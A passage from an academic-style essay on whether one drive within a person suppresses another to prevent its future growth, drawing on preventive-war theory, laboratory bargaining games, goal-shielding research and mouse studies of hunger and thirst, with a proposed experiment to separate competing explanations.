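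Something like this may happen to a person who has spent years leaving partners for jobs and jobs for partners. Their drives might stop fighting because neither the career nor the relationships still available are worth another upheaval. The conflict would really be over, but both drives could have ended up with far more if they had had a guarantee at the start.

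## Telling preventive suppression from ordinary competition

Someone working to a deadline may not notice until four o'clock that they have missed lunch. The drive to finish has suppressed their hunger all afternoon, but only because the two drives competed for the same hours. Drives compete like this all the time, so suppression alone does not show that a drive is responding to a future shift in power. Suppression is preventive only if the stronger drive suppresses its rival more than it would if the rival were not going to grow stronger.

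Nobody can observe what a drive would have done if the person had expected a different future. A test therefore has to compare cases that are alike in the present and differ only in what the person expects to happen later.

### What preventive suppression predicts

In the running example, the career drive can lock in 12.6 units of contested time by fighting this year, an amount that depends on the family drive's present influence of 0.3. The most the family drive can credibly offer for peace depends on its influence next year.

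| Family drive's expected influence next year | Career drive gets by fighting now | Best credible offer for peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.60 | 14.87 |
| 0.4 | 12.60 | 13.16 |
| 0.5 | 12.60 | 11.45 |
| 0.7 | 12.60 | 8.03 |

A drive that reacts only to present strengths would behave the same way in all four rows, whereas preventive suppression should appear in the last two. Real behaviour would be noisier, so even a general increase in suppression down the table would be good evidence of prevention. Present strengths have to stay fixed across the rows because a drive that is strong today will often be strong next year, so a person who works hard to suppress a powerful craving could be reacting to its present strength or to its expected future strength.

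Preventive suppression should also target whatever will make the rival drive grow. Suppose the person has a four-hour weekly dinner with their sister, which won't change how they live, and a one-hour weekly coffee with someone they might fall in love with. A career drive competing only for time this week would gain more by dropping the dinner, but one acting preventively would drop the coffee.

Suppression should become rarer as it gets harder, but this is weak evidence that it is preventive, because people do less of almost anything that gets harder. How long the suppression lasts is more informative. A drive competing only over what the person does tonight gains as much from a lock that opens tomorrow as from one that opens next year, but only the longer lock helps against a rival that will be stronger next month.

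Finally, a credible guarantee should reduce suppression now, even if it only takes effect later. If a future colleague will make sure the person works two long days a week from next year, the career drive has less reason to push for the postings abroad this year. A private resolution to keep working long days shouldn't have the same effect.

Two other explanations of suppression make different predictions. One is mutual inhibition, in which each active drive weakens whichever others are active at the time. The other is habit, in which the person repeats an old routine that happens to keep a rival drive weak.

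| What changes, with present strengths fixed | Preventive suppression | Mutual inhibition | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person learns that the rival will grow | Increases | Stays the same | Stays the same at first |
| One activity will make the rival grow | Concentrates on that activity | Falls on whatever is most distracting now | Follows the old routine |
| The effect will wear off before the rival grows | Decreases | Stays the same | Stays the same at first |
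| The declining drive gains a credible guarantee | Decreases | Stays the same | Stays the same at first |

Preventive suppression is harder to distinguish from a single planner correcting their own expected mistakes, because such a planner could match every prediction in the second column. For example, someone who expects to gamble once a casino opens next door, and thinks they would be wrong to, may ban themselves from it in advance even if no drive is protecting its own influence.

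Waste is one clue, since a planner who cared equally about career and family would not choose a fight that leaves 18 units to share instead of 20. A planner who thought the family drive's aims were a mistake might, however, so it also matters whether the person still approves of the postings when that drive is more influential. If they approve both at the office and on a Sunday with their nieces, they are probably correcting what they see as a mistake, but if they approve only at the office, the career drive is a better explanation. Projection bias complicates this test because the person's forecast of what they will want may also change between the two settings.

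### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose researchers recruit people who want to learn both Spanish and the guitar, so that neither counts as a temptation. For eight weeks, the participants spend half an hour each evening on lessons, divided between the two as they like. After two weeks, the researchers tell a randomly chosen half that the guitar course will soon add sessions with a band, and that these sessions doubled the guitar's share of lesson time in an earlier group. The other half will keep the current guitar course.

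Before the band sessions start, everyone can give up €5 of their fee to close the guitar course for the remaining six weeks. Someone who wants to spend every evening on Spanish can already do so for free, so paying makes sense mainly for a person who expects to want something else later. The two groups should pay equally often if only present strengths matter, but the group that expects the band should pay more often if there is preventive suppression.

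The news about the band might immediately make the guitar more attractive. To check, the researchers could compare how long the two groups practise between the announcement and the offer. If the group expecting the band is already playing more, the drives' present strengths are no longer the same in both groups.

Further groups would test the other predictions:

- Some participants can close the guitar course only until the band sessions begin.
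- Others can choose, for the same price, between closing the existing guitar lessons and closing only the band sessions.
- Others have a Spanish tutor who has reserved three evenings a week and keeps a deposit if they don't come.
- Others just write down a promise to keep three evenings for Spanish.

To test for a single planner, the researchers could randomly assign participants to receive the offer just after either a Spanish or a guitar lesson. They would also pay participants for accurately forecasting how they will divide their time. If the forecasts were the same after both lessons but participants paid more often after Spanish, a planner with settled aims would explain the result poorly.

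Such an experiment would need about 160 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if 57 per cent of one group and 41 per cent of the other paid. The test would be cheaper and better controlled in agents built from learning modules, since a researcher could change only the modules' later influence.

### Evidence from wars and laboratory games

The first prediction has some support among states. It is hard to test statistically because data on past power don't show what leaders expected. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model of future power to measure those expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war goes up, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

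The result is in the direction Fearon's theory predicts, but a forecast from a statistical model may differ from what leaders believed at the time. Growth also isn't randomly assigned, so a state that is about to grow may alarm its neighbours for other reasons. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction. If fear of attack deters states from arming openly, as in the argument Monteiro summarises, some of the strongest preventive motives never lead to war.

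In laboratory games, researchers don't have to guess what players expect, because they tell players the odds. Tingley had students play Fearon's model for money, with the same rise in influence as in the running example, from 0.3 to 0.7. In each round, the rising player proposed how to split $1. If the declining player rejected the offer, a lottery decided who would take the whole dollar in that round and all later ones, and each player paid 20 cents. The chance of another round was 0.7 for 36 students and 0.3 for another 36. In theory, the declining player should reject every first offer when that chance is 0.7, but accept any first offer of at least 73 cents when it is 0.3.

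Each student played eleven others once, then played them all again. The first time, declining players rejected first offers about equally often in the longer game (54 per cent) and the shorter one (55 per cent). The second time, they rejected 63 per cent in the longer game and 51 per cent in the shorter one. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence. Among offers of at least 70 cents, they rejected more in the longer game both times, 43 against 24 per cent the first time and 61 against 35 per cent the second. This comparison is less reliable because the rising players chose how much to offer, and their offers differed between the two games.

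A more basic limitation is that Tingley varied how likely the game was to continue, while every player faced the same shift in power. Fighting also cost less relative to the stakes in the longer game, where 20 cents was about 6 per cent of the money the players could expect to divide, compared with 14 per cent in the shorter game. Students in the shorter game rejected half of all first offers, so many were fighting for reasons other than preventing a decline. Those reasons might also lead to more fighting when its relative cost is lower. A group whose odds of winning never changed would have helped to separate them from the preventive motive.

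The gap across all offers appeared only with practice, which also fits the running example poorly, since most people face the change from career to family once. Tingley ran the longer game with students on a game theory course, who were about 9 per cent more likely to reject offers after a lecture on repeated games than before it. But the margin of error ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more likely.

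Abbink and colleagues changed more features of the situation. Their baseline game had two rounds, each with 10 tokens to divide. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 80 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent in the second, and a fight cost each player 5 tokens.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts a first-round fight | Games with a first-round fight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always | 57% |
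| Declining player starts at 70 per cent | Never | 41% |
| Rising player's second-round offer is binding | Never | 44% |
| Players can chat first | Always | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 games | Always | 37% |
| A fight costs 9 tokens | Never | 27% |
| A fight costs 1 token | Always | 72% |

The second row is a poor test of whether a smaller shift leads to less fighting, because it lowers the declining player's first-round odds and leaves the second-round odds at 30 per cent. Fighting immediately is therefore worth 9 tokens on average instead of 11, so even a player who never thought about the second round would have less reason to fight. Isolating the preventive motive would require keeping the first-round odds at 80 per cent and varying the second-round odds.

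The binding offer is a better test because it doesn't change the odds in either round. It reduced fighting by about 12 percentage points. When the rising player merely announced a plan for the second round, the size of the planned offer had no detectable effect on whether the declining player fought. This difference is what we would expect if credibility matters. But free conversation reduced fighting more than a binding offer did. Many of the pairs who chatted seem to have agreed to split the total equally.

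Fairness also explains part of the pattern for costs. When a fight cost 9 tokens, an offer of just over 7 should have been enough to prevent it, but declining players tended to hold out for all 10. Getting all 10 would leave the two players equal if the rising player then took the whole second round.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was going to shift, whether the players also had private information made no significant difference. That fits the claim that preventive conflict can occur without misunderstanding or bluff.

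Expectations can also cause conflict in other ways. In a rivalry game run by Villeval and co-authors, players challenged their rivals most often when economic prospects were declining and least often when prospects were improving. The researchers explain this through psychological costs and reciprocity. Similarly, a person who expects a bad year overall may have more inner conflict even if no drive is going to gain on another, so a test for preventive suppression among drives has to hold the total benefit constant.

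None of these games shows whether a declining side targets the sources of its rival's growth. *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would come closer. In the game, closer trade increases the total but also makes the rising side grow faster, and in some versions the declining side can use sanctions to reduce the shift. Dong and Huang predict war at medium levels of trade, where sanctions are weak, and peace at high levels, where the threat of severe sanctions restrains the rising side.

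### Goals that crowd out other goals

The rivals in these games are separate people or states, and the evidence on goals within one person is much less direct. *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reported six studies of goal shielding. When people were committed to an active goal, alternative goals came to mind less readily. Someone preparing for a promotion interview might not think of their running club all week.

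Goal shielding depended on people's commitment to the active goal, tenacity, dislike of uncertainty, anxiety and depression. None of these factors concerns how strong the alternative goal will be later. Goal shielding is therefore evidence of present competition, and mutual inhibition explains it well. It is also useful at the time because it prevents distraction, although a person who shields a goal too well may miss signs of danger, such as the smell of smoke.

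Shielding was stronger against alternatives that served the same overall purpose as the active goal, and weaker against alternatives that helped to achieve the active goal. The stronger shielding could be preventive, since a goal that can replace the active one may be the greatest threat to it. But it could also be ordinary competition, since a person who needs only one way to serve a purpose has no current use for a second. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could lead some people to expect that the alternative will become much easier next month, while keeping it equally attractive today.

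If-then plans, which specify in advance how to respond to an unwelcome thought or feeling, come closer to anticipation. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) reports two field experiments in which these plans helped dieters with junk food cravings and athletes with disruptive thoughts. A person who makes such a plan expects the craving to come. But a single planner easily explains this, and the craving doesn't have to be growing stronger from month to month. Once made, the plan may also work much like a habit, without further forecasting.

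The same is true of commitment savings. In a 2006 field experiment, the economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had chosen, and 202 opened one. Women who in an earlier survey had been more impatient about immediate rewards than about distant ones were more likely to open one.

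People who lock up their own money probably expect to want it too soon. But the preference reversals Ainslie describes are enough to make the account attractive, even if the temptation to spend is equally strong every month. Some clients may also have wanted a good reason to refuse relatives who asked for money. It would be better evidence of preventive suppression if people took the account more often when they expected the temptation to grow, for instance because a free-spending friend was about to move in.

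### Hungry and thirsty mice

In *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016) studied mouse AgRP neurons, which help regulate appetite. They found that hunger suppressed thirst, anxious behaviour, innate fear and interest in other mice.

Hunger often suppressed the mice's other drives only when they could get at food. That counts against a preventive explanation, because we would expect suppression that served to keep rival drives weak in the future to occur whether or not food was nearby. Burnett and colleagues conclude that the mice's choices take account of "anticipated yield", but this is an expectation about food, not an expectation that thirst or fear will become more influential.

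Suppression also varies with current need. According to *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, mice that had fasted for 24 hours were less anxious than those that had fasted for 12 hours or eaten freely. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety even in fed mice. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* plausibly explains such effects by the risks a starving animal may have to take to find food. Mutual inhibition that adjusts to current need can explain all of these findings.

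*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea and colleagues, 2023) examines how mice switch between hunger and thirst. The researchers placed 15 mice that were both hungry and thirsty in front of two spouts, one for liquid food and one for water. A smell signalled when a reward was available, and the mouse got food or water depending on which spout it licked first.

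The mice chose the same reward in runs that averaged about sixteen choices, by the researchers' fitted curve, then suddenly switched to the other before the first need was completely satisfied. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Its last choice predicted the next one better than the relative strength of its needs did.

Richman and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that contains no forecast, although from outside such a run could look like hunger keeping thirst from taking control. They represented the mouse's current goal as a ball moving at random over a landscape with two hollows, one for food and one for water. Greater thirst deepens the water hollow, and drinking makes it shallower. The ball usually stays in its hollow but occasionally crosses the ridge into the other one. The model correctly predicted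 that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait, even if its needs hadn't changed.

The researchers could predict a mouse's next choice from its brain activity before the smell arrived. This shows only that the current goal persisted between choices, and is not evidence of foresight. When they artificially activated thirst neurons in mice that were hungry but not thirsty, the mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. Chance and present need are enough to explain both the long runs of the same choice and the switches.

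Some animals in Ainslie's review blocked a tempting reward in advance. This came closer to preventive suppression, but preference reversals and learning from past rewards can explain it.

Richman and colleagues' technique could support a sharper test. A tone could warn a mouse that artificial thirst will begin in a few minutes, and the mouse could press a lever to shut off the water spout for a while, losing some food by doing so. If one drive preventively suppresses another, the mouse should press the lever more often after the tone than without it, with hunger and thirst the same in both conditions. It should press less often if the spout will reopen before the thirst begins.
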